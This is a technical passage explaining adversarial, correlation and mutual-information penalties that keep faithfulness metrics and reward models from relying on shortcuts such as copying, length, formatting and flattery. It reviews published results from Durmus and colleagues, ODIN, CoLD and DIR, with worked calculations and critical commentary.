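| Encoder's gradient at λ = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 |
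| New weight without the adversary | 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.40 |
| New weight with the adversary | 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.40 | 0.5 − 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.30 |

The learning rate is 0.1. In the same step, the scoring head's weight falls from 1 to 0.925. The adversary's prediction was too low, so its weight rises from 1 to 1.075.

Both weights fall, and the adversary doubles the size of both changes. Each weight changes in proportion to its input, so the weight on the feature, w2, falls faster than the weight on content only because s happens to be larger than c. A single example is not enough for the encoder to separate content from the feature.

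Adversarial training separates content from the feature by averaging gradients over many examples in which the two vary independently. With the same starting weights, suppose c and s are uncorrelated across the examples, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The adversary now predicts s from h = 0.5c + 0.5s, and its error is h − s = 0.5c − 0.5s. The gradients for the weights on content and the feature are the averages of this error times c and times s, which are 0.5 and −0.5. Reversing them raises the weight on content by 0.05 and lowers the weight on the feature by 0.05. Content gains weight because it acts as noise that makes s harder for the adversary to recover from h. If content and the feature are correlated, hiding the feature completely also removes the part of content that varies with it, as discussed in a later section.

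### Choosing λ and raising it gradually

At the start of training, the adversary's parameters are random, and so is its advice about which parts of h carry the feature. Ganin and colleagues therefore start λ at 0 and raise it toward 1 with the formula in the loop above:

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

where p is the share of training completed. This gives the adversary time to learn before its reversed gradient has much influence on the encoder. The delay is short. λ is already 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. The researchers used the schedule only for the encoder and kept the weight on the adversary's own update at 1, so that it would learn as fast as the other head. They did not tune the schedule.

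Durmus and colleagues adopted it for their faithfulness metric. A slow start seems especially sensible there, because a strong gradient from a randomly initialized adversary could damage what the encoder learned in pretraining, with no benefit.

Large errors can also disrupt training later on. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), which applies the method to speech synthesis, warns that an outlier may give the adversary a very large gradient and make learning unstable. One remedy is gradient clipping, which caps the gradient's size. Density is a likely source of outliers, since one long copied passage can raise it to many times its usual value.

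The final value of λ is harder to choose than the schedule. Ganin and colleagues tried nine values between 0.01 and 1 on product reviews, and their procedure most often selected one near 0.31. Choosing λ only by agreement with human judges would usually favor a small value, because the shortcut helps predict human scores in ordinary data, so a second measure is needed. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained many versions of their hiring scorer and compared them on scoring error and on the gap between men's and women's scores. They discarded any version if another did at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. From the remaining versions with an acceptable error, they chose the one with the smallest gap. For length or density, the second measure could be accuracy on test cases where the feature no longer helps predict the score.

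### Designing the adversary

An adversary has to be powerful enough to find any trace of the feature that the scoring head could use. The theory in Ganin and colleagues' paper requires the adversary to be able to compute every function that the other head can, so it needs to be at least as deep as the scoring head. There is little other guidance on its size. Most of the paper's image experiments used adversaries with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, which the researchers call an arbitrary choice. A larger adversary can detect more complicated traces, but it can also memorize individual training texts. Its gradient then penalizes the encoder for details that would not reveal the feature in a new text.

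With a reversal layer, the adversary takes one step for each step of the encoder. Training can instead alternate between the two, with the adversary taking several steps while the encoder is held fixed. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) alternate in this way in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They update the network that predicts the shortcut feature before each update of the reward model, and give that network a learning rate of 0.001, 500 times the reward model's. Both measures help it adapt as the representation changes.

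Extra steps take time, though, and don't always help. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes a related method for image models that originally had three training steps per round, one of them repeated a chosen number of times. A reversal layer reduced these to a single step. The faster version labelled image regions equally well and had one fewer setting to tune.

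The adversary can predict the feature as a number or as a category. A number keeps all the detail, but units and outliers can cause problems. Categories avoid these problems but ignore differences within a category. If 400 and 900 words both count as "long", the encoder may still distinguish them without penalty. Li and colleagues considered the exact number of tokens too difficult to predict from a reward model's representation, so their network compares the representations of two responses to the same prompt and predicts which response is longer. This suits preference pairs, where only the difference between two scores affects the loss, but the label is the same whether one response is longer by 5 tokens or by 500.

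Developers must also decide whether the adversary receives the representation h or only the score. The score is computed from h, so removing information about the feature from h also removes it from the score. However, h can contain length in full while the scoring head ignores it, which does no harm if h has no other use. An adversary that receives only the score constrains the encoder less and leaves more information available to the scoring head. But a new scoring head trained on the same h could pick up the shortcut again.

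Hiding a feature in h can also change the scale of the representation. If every number in h shrinks by 20%, a linear scoring head with no constant term lowers a score of 4 to 3.2, even though the order of the texts stays the same. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) were concerned about this effect in *Adversarial Topic-aware Prompt-tuning for Cross-topic Automated Essay Scoring*, where they wanted an essay grader to learn features shared across topics. Their grader has one branch that predicts numeric scores and another that sorts essays into four levels. They apply adversarial training only in the sorting branch, where they expect changes of scale to matter less.

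### Penalizing correlation instead

A simpler method does without a trained adversary and adds the correlation between score and feature to the loss:

L = L_score + λ · ρ(F, S)²

Here F is the score, S is the feature, and ρ is their Pearson correlation over the current batch. Some versions use the absolute value of ρ instead of its square. According to Li and colleagues, several earlier methods for reward models penalize a Pearson correlation, including ODIN, whose loss a later section describes.

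This penalty is closely related to adversarial training. Imagine an adversary that receives only the score and predicts the feature as a·F + b. With the best possible a and b, half its mean squared error is ½ · Var(S) · (1 − ρ²). Putting this into the minimax objective gives

L_score − (λ/2) · Var(S) · (1 − ρ²) = L_score + (λ/2) · Var(S) · ρ² − constant

which is the correlation penalty with a different weight. The penalty thus amounts to a linear adversary that is always at its best. There is no second network to train and no danger of it falling behind.

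Estimating ρ requires a reasonably large batch. Even when the score and the feature are unrelated, their correlation in a batch of 16 will typically be about 0.26 away from zero by chance, compared with about 0.09 in a batch of 128.

The main weakness is that Pearson correlation detects only straight-line relationships. Suppose a grader receives equal numbers of essays with 200, 300 and 400 words, and gives every 300-word essay a 5 and all the others a 3. Length completely determines the score, but the score rises as much from 200 to 300 words as it falls from 300 to 400, so the correlation and the penalty are both zero. Opposite relationships can also cancel out across a data set, for example if a reward model gives higher scores to long answers on history questions and to short answers on arithmetic questions.

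An adversary can also fail in this way. If it receives only the score and predicts the number of words with squared error, its best guess is the average length for that score. That average is 300 words for essays with a 5 and also for essays with a 3, which are equally likely to have 200 or 400 words. The adversary therefore does no better than one that ignores the score, however many layers it has. An adversary that predicts one of three length categories would detect the dependence, because essays with a 5 always have 300 words and essays with a 3 never do.

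### Penalizing mutual information

Mutual information measures dependence of any form. For a feature S and a representation h, it is

I(S; h) = average of log [ p(s, h) / (p(s) · p(h)) ]

where p(s, h) is the probability of seeing the two values together, and p(s) and p(h) are the probabilities of seeing each one separately. If S and h are independent, p(s, h) equals p(s) · p(h), the logarithm is 0, and so is the mutual information. In every other case it is positive. In the essay example, the mutual information between length and score is 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), out of a possible 1.10 if the score revealed the exact length. The objective becomes

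L = L_score + λ · I(S; h)

or the same expression with the score F in place of h.

The adversary's loss is also related to the mutual information I(S; h). If the adversary predicts categories and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, the lowest loss it can reach is H(S) − I(S; h). Here H(S), the entropy of S, measures how uncertain the feature is before h is known. Because H(S) is constant, raising a perfect adversary's loss is equivalent to lowering the mutual information. A real adversary has a higher loss than a perfect one, so H(S) − L_adv underestimates the information that remains. A low value could mean that the encoder has hidden the feature or that the adversary is weak.

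Exact mutual information is easy to compute for three essay lengths and two scores. It is very difficult for a representation with thousands of dimensions, when p(s, h) is unknown. Li and colleagues therefore penalize an estimated upper bound called CLUB (contrastive log-ratio upper bound). It uses a network q that gives a probability for each value of the feature:

CLUB = average of log q(own feature value | h) − average of log q(another example's feature value | h)

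The two averages are equal if h contains no information about the feature, because q then gives the same probabilities for every text. If h does contain information about the feature, q gives a text's own value a higher probability than values taken from other texts, so the difference between the averages is positive.

The bound can be far above the true value. If the longer response is equally often first and second in a pair, and h reveals which one is longer with 90% accuracy, the true mutual information is 0.37 nats, but CLUB gives 0.88 even when q's probabilities are exactly right. An overestimate is safer here than an underestimate, because pushing it down to zero would force the true value to zero as well. However, CLUB is sure to be an upper bound only if q is accurate, so the developer must keep training q as the representation changes. This brings back the main difficulty of adversarial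 training, which is that the feature can appear to be gone when the network has only fallen behind.

The mutual information penalty also covers only the version of the feature that the developer supplies. If S records which of two responses is longer, the penalty can reach zero while h still contains information about how much longer that response is. If the feature has a real link to quality, the penalty removes that link too, as do the correlation penalty and the ordinary adversary.

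## Did it work for a metric of summary faithfulness?

It worked in the experiment that introduced the idea. Durmus and colleagues trained a faithfulness metric against an adversary that predicted density, and the metric ranked summarization systems more accurately than the same metric trained without it. But almost all of the gain seems to come from comparisons among about eight systems, and there appears to be no published replication.

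### Training with and without the adversary

The metric learned from FactCC's synthetic data, which consist of article sentences that a program transformed into faithful and unfaithful summaries. These data probably encourage a metric to rely on density, although Durmus and colleagues don't discuss this. A 20-word sentence copied whole has a density of 20. If the program replaces the eleventh word with one that isn't in the article, copied fragments of 10 and 9 words remain, and density falls to (100 + 81)/20 = 9.05. A classifier can often spot such a change from the break in the copied words, without comparing the two sentences' meanings.

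Durmus and colleagues fine-tuned Electra on these data to match the encoder in DAE. The original FactCC used BERT, an older pretrained model, so they also trained FactCC-Electra, which uses the new encoder but has no adversary. Comparing it with the adversarial metric isolates the effect of the density predictor.

The human ratings came from *SummEval* (2020), in which three experts rated the faithfulness of summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column of the table covers only the systems that were both abstractive (density below 30) and faithful (human faithfulness above 4.5).

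| Metric | Correlation with density | Ranking accuracy, all pairs | Ranking accuracy, faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.59 | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 0.76 | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC-Electra, no adversary | not reported | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| FactCC-Electra with adversary | 0.28 | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Replacing BERT with Electra made the ranking worse, so a better encoder can't explain the gain. Adding the adversary then raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points across all pairs and by 31.5 points in the smaller group.

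We don't have a density correlation for FactCC-Electra, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 0.59 to 0.28 came from the adversary and how much from the new encoder.

A lower correlation with density isn't always better, either. Density correlated with the human ratings at roughly 0.38, so a perfect metric's correlation with density would probably be higher than the adversarial metric's 0.28. The adversarial metric may have lost some legitimate information, or its scores may just contain random errors, which would also lower the correlation.

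### Why overall accuracy rose

Accuracy over all pairs rose even though the metric was trained not to use density, which alone ranks 81.0% of the pairs correctly. Durmus and colleagues don't explain why.

Judging by SummEval's published averages, eight of the 16 systems meet the definition of the smaller group, including the pretrained models T5, BART and Pegasus. These eight form 28 of the 120 pairs of systems, so we can calculate the accuracy on the other 92.

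| | All 120 pairs | 28 pairs in the group | Other 92 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without adversary | 93.4 | 7.8 | 85.7 (93.1%) |
| Correct with adversary | 102.3 | 16.6 | 85.7 (93.2%) |

(The counts are fractional because the published accuracies are averages over 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the data.)

On this estimate, the adversary fixed about nine pairs in the group and changed almost nothing elsewhere. The estimate is rough because SummEval calculated density over the full test set, while the experiment probably used only the rated articles. With seven systems in the group, accuracy on the remaining pairs would have risen by about 2 points, and with nine it would have fallen by about 3.

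The gain inside the group probably came from removing a misleading preference for copying. FactCC-Electra's accuracy of 27.7% means it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. T5, for example, had a faithfulness score of 4.93 and a density of 13.0, while Pointer Generator, an older system, had a faithfulness score of 4.65 and a density of 26.1. A metric that rewards copying will tend to rank Pointer Generator above T5.

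Outside the group, many pairs are easy to rank correctly without using density. Three systems had faithfulness scores of only 3.27, 3.40 and 4.25, and 39 of the 92 pairs compare one of them with a system that scored at least 0.4 points higher. Another 40 pairs compare a member of the group with one of five systems that copy heavily and score between 4.96 and 4.99. The adversarial metric got only about six of the 92 pairs wrong, so it must have ranked the heavy copiers higher in most of these 40 pairs. It may have done so because copied sentences contain few errors to detect. It may also have kept some information about density, and the published results can't separate these explanations.

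### How strong is the evidence?

An accuracy of 59.2% is not far above guessing, especially with so few systems. The pairs aren't independent, because moving one system up or down a ranking changes several comparisons at once. A random ordering of eight systems would get at least 17 of the 28 pairs right about 27% of the time, and eight or fewer right about 9% of the time. Even the baseline's poor result could therefore be partly due to chance.

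Durmus and colleagues report that the adversarial metric did significantly better than FactCC and DAE in this group, using a one-tailed bootstrap test at the 5% level. They probably resampled summaries, in which case the test accounts for chance in the choice of articles but not in the choice of systems. The result could still differ with another set of eight systems.

Some of the human scores are also nearly tied. Four of the eight systems scored between 4.90 and 4.95, and a difference of 0.01 between two systems is about three points in total over 300 ratings. The experts' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was 0.41 in the first round and rose to 0.71 after a second, in which they could see one another's scores. Ratings like these are enough to identify a bad system, but not to rank four good ones reliably.

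The choice of articles also matters. SummEval's density averages for the full test set would rank 50% to 57% of the 28 pairs correctly, depending on which version of Pegasus is included, whereas Durmus and colleagues report 40.5%. A program measures density exactly, so a gap this large is a reason to distrust small differences between metrics in this group.

The experiment covers one feature and one data set. Durmus and colleagues did not report results for final values of λ other than 1, so it's unclear whether a weaker penalty would have worked as well or a stronger one would have worked better. They also did not report repeated training runs, although changing the encoder alone shifted accuracy in the small group by more than 10 points.

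There is also no example-level correlation between the adversarial metric and human ratings. Errors on individual summaries partly cancel out in system averages, so a metric could rank systems well but be of little use for deciding whether a particular summary is safe to publish. Durmus and colleagues call their findings "initial promising results", which seems fair.

### What happened afterwards

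Durmus and colleagues released the trained model, so other researchers could have tested it on new data. Two later stress tests of faithfulness metrics, *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) and *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025), study newer metrics and don't include it.

Researchers rarely report how closely a new metric correlates with density, but some work on medical summarization does. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, found that metrics without exposure to clinical text relied too much on copying. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) gives correlations with density of 0.78, 0.42 and 0.42 for the metric FactScore. As with DAE, these correlations alone don't show that the metric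 relies on copying.

Faithfulness scoring has meanwhile moved toward prompted language models and small specialized checkers. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language-model evaluators correlated best with human judgment in several studies, but that they recognize faithful statements much better than unfaithful ones. MiniCheck, a specialized checker with 770 million parameters, was trained on synthetic errors, as FactCC was. According to *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), it matches GPT-4's accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 data sets of human-labeled claims, at about 1/400 of the cost.

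*Beyond Consensus* (2026) still uses the old SummEval data to test language-model judges on summaries from seven systems, which would give only 21 pairs for a system-level comparison.

### Do newer scorers still reward copying?

Godbole and Jia tested five scorers for the shortcut: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three MiniCheck models. They grouped the claims in LLM-AggreFact by the share of each claim's two-word sequences that also occur in the source, then calculated accuracy separately for supported and unsupported claims.

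All five scorers tended to reject supported claims that used new wording. They also missed many unsupported claims that overlapped heavily with the source. In summarization and long-form question answering, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. One would expect these errors from a scorer that treats copied wording as a sign of support.

But part of this pattern could arise because some errors are hard to spot. An unsupported claim that copies nearly all its wording from the source may differ from it by a single word, which any reader could easily miss. Godbole and Jia also warn that some of the human labels may be wrong or ambiguous. They conclude only that word overlap may be a significant component of how these metrics behave.

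Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network to predict human faithfulness labels from surface features alone, such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the network classified it correctly with high confidence, and hard if the network was wrong by more than a narrow margin. Six metrics, including a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, all did worse on the hard summaries. But mislabelled summaries would also tend to be classed as hard, so this drop doesn't come only from shortcuts.

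Their editing experiments are more informative because they compare versions of the same summary. Ramprasad and Wallace started with unfaithful summaries, each paired with a minimally corrected version. They added random sentences from the source to the unfaithful summaries, which increases copying without correcting the error. For SummaC-Conv (a metric built on an entailment model), UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, the added sentences often raised the score at least as much as the correction did.

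Even this doesn't prove that the metrics measure copying. An added source sentence is true, so a metric that averages over sentences correctly scores a larger share of the summary as supported. Appending the unfinished phrase "the document discusses" avoids this problem, because the phrase states no fact. It raised the scores of the same four metrics by about 0.10 to 0.15, roughly as much as a factual correction. The metrics are clearly responding to something other than faithfulness, though in this case it is a stock phrase and not density.

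GPT-4o-mini held up much better. It scored corrected summaries higher and changed its scores little after either kind of addition. Its main weakness, which a density adversary would not reduce, was that it tended to judge claims by what it had learned in training. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it source documents that contradicted well-known facts, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases. With accurate documents, it made the equivalent mistake in 0.2% of cases.

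Prompted language models therefore seem less vulnerable to added copied text than specialized metrics, but GPT-4-turbo's errors still varied with overlap in Godbole and Jia's data. All the scorers in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the best judges available in 2026.

The shortcut may also matter less for newer summaries. *UniSumEval* (2024) found a trade-off between new wording and faithfulness in summaries from older systems and open-source language models, but not in those from proprietary language models such as GPT-4-turbo. Where copying no longer predicts faithfulness, rewarding it doesn't make a scorer more accurate and may lower the scores of good summaries that use new wording. *GenerationPrograms* (2025), for example, used MiniCheck to compare ways of summarizing retrieved documents and found that extractive summaries scored highest for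 faithfulness on average. That ranking may be correct, but MiniCheck's trouble with paraphrase could produce the same result.

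## How have reward models been trained to ignore length, format and flattery?

Most methods add a penalty to the reward model's loss. The penalty grows as the reward carries more information about the unwanted feature. In published tests, researchers planted a preference for bold text and lists in the training data, and such penalties almost eliminated it. The preference for long responses has been harder to remove.

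### Why reward models need this more than metrics do

As noted earlier, reinforcement learning pushes a language model toward whatever the reward model overrates. Training usually maximizes

average reward − β · KL(trained model, starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

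Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely before training, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.05 higher. That error would hardly matter in a metric, but with β = 0.02, the optimal policy makes the longer response e^2.5, or about 12, times as likely as the shorter one. Training normally stops before reaching that ratio, but every step moves toward it.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) first tested whether tuning reinforcement learning settings could prevent this. The researchers trained Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of the untrained version. The win score was 50 plus the percentage of comparisons won, minus the percentage lost. A larger β kept the responses short but lowered the win score. Capping the reward helped only with careful tuning. In PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, a tighter limit on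 the size of each update raised the win score by about 2.5 points. The researchers found no simple rule for combining these settings, so they changed the reward model instead.

### A second model that absorbs the shortcut

An early method came from Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*. As Chen and colleagues describe it, a small reward model learns the biases while a larger one learns the true reward. The method is a product of experts, a general technique for combining two models by multiplying their probabilities. If the models give a response the probabilities p1 and p2 of winning a comparison, the combined probability is

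p1 · p2 / (p1 · p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2))

For two Bradley-Terry models, this equals σ(d1 + d2), where d1 and d2 are the two models' differences in reward between the responses, so multiplying the probabilities is the same as adding the rewards.

The earlier example, in which the longer response wins 70% of the pairs, shows why this can help. Suppose the small model always scores the longer response 0.85 higher, which amounts to predicting a 70% chance that it wins. When the longer response wins, the combined model's prediction is off by 0.3, and training raises the large model's reward for that response in proportion. When it loses, the prediction is off by 0.7, and training lowers the reward in proportion. On average, the increase (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21) and the decrease (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21) cancel out, so training doesn't teach the large model to reward length.

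But the loss would be just as low if the large model supplied the 0.85 and the small model supplied nothing, so something else has to keep the preference for length in the small model. Even then, the small model will learn everything that length predicts, including any real advantage of longer responses, such as covering more of the question.

### ODIN's two heads

ODIN replaces the small model with a second scoring head. Both heads are single linear layers that read the same representation. One produces a quality reward, r_Q, and the other a length reward, r_len. The developer discards the length head after training and uses only r_Q for reinforcement learning. The ranking loss has the same additive form as a product of experts:

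L_rank = −log σ(r_Q(better) + r_len(better) − r_Q(worse) − r_len(worse))

A second loss settles which head should carry length. With ℓ for the number of tokens in a response and ρ for the Pearson correlation over the current batch, it is

L_length = |ρ(r_Q, ℓ)| − ρ(r_len, ℓ)

Its minimum is −1, which it reaches when the quality reward has no correlation with length and the length reward has a perfect one. A third loss, |w_Q · w_len|, pushes the two heads' weight vectors toward a right angle so that they read different directions in the representation. Both of the added losses would also favor a quality head whose weights are all zero, so ODIN fixes the scale of each weight vector. The total loss is

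L = L_rank + λ_L · L_length(better responses) + λ_L · L_length(worse responses) + λ_O · |w_Q · w_len|

Chen and colleagues set both λ values to 1 without much tuning. They trained on 22,065 preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. The better response was longer in 66% of the test pairs. The table shows the Kendall correlation between reward and length, which depends only on how each ranks the responses, followed by accuracy on the test pairs.

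| Reward model | Correlation with length | All pairs | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.422 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the right-angle loss | −0.04 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 0.008 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappeared, but accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The abstract of the first version of *ODIN* states that the method "almost eliminates" the correlation, and a later version omits "almost".

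The last two columns show that when the shorter response was better, ODIN still chose the longer one more than half the time. Over all pairs, it chose the longer response about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for the human judges. Some of the gap between the columns could arise because short responses are often obviously bad, which would make pairs easier to judge when the longer response is better. But a correlation of zero clearly doesn't mean that length has stopped affecting which response in a pair is chosen.

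The correlation between length and reward can be low even when a reward model favors longer responses, because it mixes responses to different prompts. Suppose the two responses to a quick question have 50 and 100 words, and the two responses to a harder one have 300 and 350. If a reward model gives the longer response in each pair a 1 and the shorter one a 0, the correlation over all four is only 0.2. ODIN also computes its penalty separately for the better responses and the worse ones, so the penalty seldom compares two responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison reinforcement learning depends on.

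Still, ODIN led to better language models. GPT-4 tends to rate longer responses higher, so Chen and colleagues compared models with similar average lengths. They trained many models with different settings and took the best win score that each method achieved at each length. ODIN scored higher at every average length from 210 tokens up, with both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm. The ordinary reward model had some advantages, since its results included runs with capped rewards and length penalties and came from a larger search over settings.

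Eight college students also compared responses to 60 prompts at each of three average lengths, roughly 220, 238 and 265 tokens. They preferred the ODIN models at all three, most clearly at the longest.

The ODIN model and the ordinary model scored about the same on most benchmarks. At 260 tokens, the ODIN model scored 34.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 33.7% for the ordinary model. The paper states that ODIN models could do better at every length, but at this length the ordinary model led on two of the four benchmarks by less than half a point.

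### CoLD and the length of single steps

Some reward models for mathematics score each step of a solution, so that a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning doesn't get full credit. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that these scorers also favor length. They lengthened steps by repeating them or by having a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite them in more words without changing the content. In a manual check of 300 rewritten sentences, 95.3% kept their original meaning. The longer versions consistently got higher scores.

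CoLD trains a scorer r with 7 billion parameters together with a much smaller bias estimator b. The estimator receives a scrambled copy of the text. Random noise changes each token's ID number by up to five, which replaces words with unrelated ones but leaves the number of tokens the same. The estimator can therefore learn about length but little about the argument. With ℓ for the number of tokens in a step, the loss is

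L = cross-entropy(correctness label, r · σ(b)) + 0.1 · ρ(r, ℓ)² − 0.5 · ρ(b, ℓ)²

The correlation terms discourage r from tracking length and encourage b to track it. After training, the score of a step is

r · σ(b) − c · σ(b) − α · ℓ = (r − c) · σ(b) − α · ℓ

where the developer chooses c and α. Zheng and colleagues present this as subtracting the part of the score that comes from length alone. However, the right-hand side shows that σ(b) multiplies the score's distance from c. If r is above c, a larger σ(b) raises the final score. The loss also rewards b equally for rising or falling with length, because it squares the correlation. Only the last term, an ordinary length penalty, is certain to count against a longer step.

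The main test is choosing the best of 16 solutions to a problem, where the lowest-scoring step determines a solution's score. The results are averages over two sets of math problems, MATH500 and GSM-Plus.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CoLD | Length, ordinary | Length, CoLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 57.9% | 61.5% | 440 | 258 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 48.2% | 49.3% | 445 | 308 |
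| MuggleMath-13B | 44.8% | 45.9% | 350 | 276 |

The reductions in length look larger than they would be in ordinary use. Eight of the 16 solutions to each problem are artificially lengthened copies of the other eight, so a scorer can choose much shorter solutions by picking the original of each pair. Both versions are equally correct, so the gains in accuracy must come from choosing a solution from a different pair. For two of the three models, those gains are only about one point.

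Removing parts of CoLD helps explain the largest gain. Without the plain length penalty (the α · ℓ term), accuracy on the Llama solutions fell only from 61.5% to 60.7%, but average length rose from 258 to 366. So joint training of the scorer and estimator produced most of the accuracy gain, and the penalty produced more than half of the shortening.

Developers can also keep an existing scorer fixed and train only the estimator. When Zheng and colleagues tried this with three other scorers, average accuracy changed by −0.9 to +2.2 points. They also used a CoLD scorer to train a small language model, which became more accurate and wrote shorter solutions.

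### DIR's classifier

Li and colleagues call their method DIR, for "debiasing via information optimization for reward models". It is the closest of these methods to a trained adversary, with a small two-layer classifier in that role. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Take a batch of 128 preference pairs, each with a label b. For length, b is 1 if the better response is longer and 0 if it is shorter.
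2. Run both responses through the reward model and subtract the worse response's representation from the better one's.
3. Train the classifier to predict b from this difference, holding the reward model fixed.
4. Compute the Bradley-Terry loss, and use the updated classifier to estimate the information that the difference carries about b.
5. Update the reward model to lower the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times this estimate.

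The method can be adapted to other features by changing only the label, for example to record which response is flattering or formatted instead of which one is longer. Training took 67 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 50 minutes for an ordinary reward model.

The estimate in step 4 is the upper bound on mutual information described earlier, CLUB. For a feature with two values it has a simple form. Let z be the classifier's log-odds that b is 1, and let p be the share of pairs in the batch where b really is 1. CLUB subtracts the average log-probability of all the labels in the batch from the log-probability of a pair's own label. Because log σ(z) − log σ(−z) = z, this comes to (1 − p) · z for a pair where b is 1, and −p · z for a pair where b is 0. Averaging over the batch gives

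CLUB = p(1 − p) · (average z where b = 1 − average z where b = 0)

The penalty is therefore proportional to the gap between the classifier's average log-odds for the two kinds of pair. In the earlier example, with evenly split pairs and 90% accuracy, the gap is 3.5, which gives the same CLUB of 0.88. If the classifier can only guess, the gap and the CLUB are both zero.

The paper appears to give its debiasing loss the wrong sign. It defines the loss as minus CLUB, then has the reward model minimize the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times the debiasing loss. A reward model that revealed length with 90% accuracy would have a debiasing loss of −0.88, while one that revealed nothing would have a loss of 0, so minimizing this loss would encourage the model to reveal length. CLUB has to enter the total with a plus sign, and the experiments presumably used one, since DIR did weaken several biases. *CoLD*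 has a similar inconsistency. Its printed algorithm subtracts the estimator's correlation loss, but its formula adds it. Subtracting the loss would teach the estimator to track length less closely.

With the correct sign, DIR differs from gradient reversal in how strongly it pushes the encoder to hide the feature. Under gradient reversal, the push from each pair is proportional to the adversary's error, so it almost vanishes when the adversary gives the right label a probability of 99%, which is when the feature is easiest to read. Under DIR, a pair contributes (1 − p) or p to the push regardless of the classifier's confidence. However, DIR's penalty has no lower limit, so the sign flips described earlier can make it negative until the classifier adapts.

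### DIR and length

For length, Li and colleagues trained reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection and tested them on the responses in RM-Bench. The Pearson correlation between reward and length was 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 for DIR, the lowest of the methods they tested. The reduction is modest. In a linear model, length would explain 28% of the variation in the ordinary model's rewards and 22% in DIR's.

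The correlation under ordinary training is surprising because the better responses in the training data were shorter on average, at 623 tokens compared with 707 for the worse ones (including the prompt). Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary training can produce a preference for length even when the data contain no such preference. But the averages don't show how often the longer response was the better one. That could have been true of most pairs if a few of the worse responses were extremely long. The RM-Bench correlation also combines prompts about code, mathematics and safety, which may differ in typical length and reward.

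DIR doesn't directly aim for a correlation of zero, either. The better response always comes first in the subtraction, so if b were completely hidden, the reward differences would have the same distribution whether the better response was longer or shorter. The reward model would then be equally accurate on both kinds of pair. If it is right 70% of the time on each, and the better response is longer in 66% of pairs, it will choose the longer response in 0.66 × 0.7 + 0.34 × 0.3 = 56% of pairs. It still favors longer responses, but only because its choices tend to match those of people who often preferred them.

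Accuracy on RM-Bench's three splits is therefore a better test. With λ = 1, DIR scored 88.9% on Easy pairs, 73.6% on Normal pairs and 47.9% on Hard pairs, where the better response has the plainer style. The 41-point gap between Easy and Hard shows that style still determined the outcome of many comparisons. Some of the gap may come from Markdown, which the length classifier doesn't target. A much stronger penalty narrows the gap but has drawbacks, which a later section covers.

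### Bold text, lists and flattery

DIR got its best results in a test where Li and colleagues deliberately biased the training data toward certain formatting. They started with 71,600 preference pairs and added pairs in which the two responses had identical content, but the label favored the one in bold (0.7% of the training pairs) or the one formatted as a list (1.4%). The table shows how often each reward model then preferred the formatted version. An unbiased model would prefer it close to 50% of the time.

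| Method | Bold preferred | List preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary training without the planted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% |
| Format Decoupling | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% |

About 2% of the pairs were enough to create a very strong preference. DIR removed nearly all of it, as did Format Decoupling, an earlier method that penalizes a Pearson correlation. A more general measure of dependence has less of an advantage here because a response either has the formatting or doesn't, so there is no curved relationship that a correlation would fail to measure.

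Deleting the planted pairs also worked, but Li and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy on all four parts of RewardBench by 3.7 to 7.6 points. That is a large drop for removing a few pairs that contained no information about quality. DIR scored 5.3 points below ordinary training on the easiest part and 6.5 to 8.7 points above it on the other three. Without repeated training runs, it's hard to know how much of either result is due to chance.

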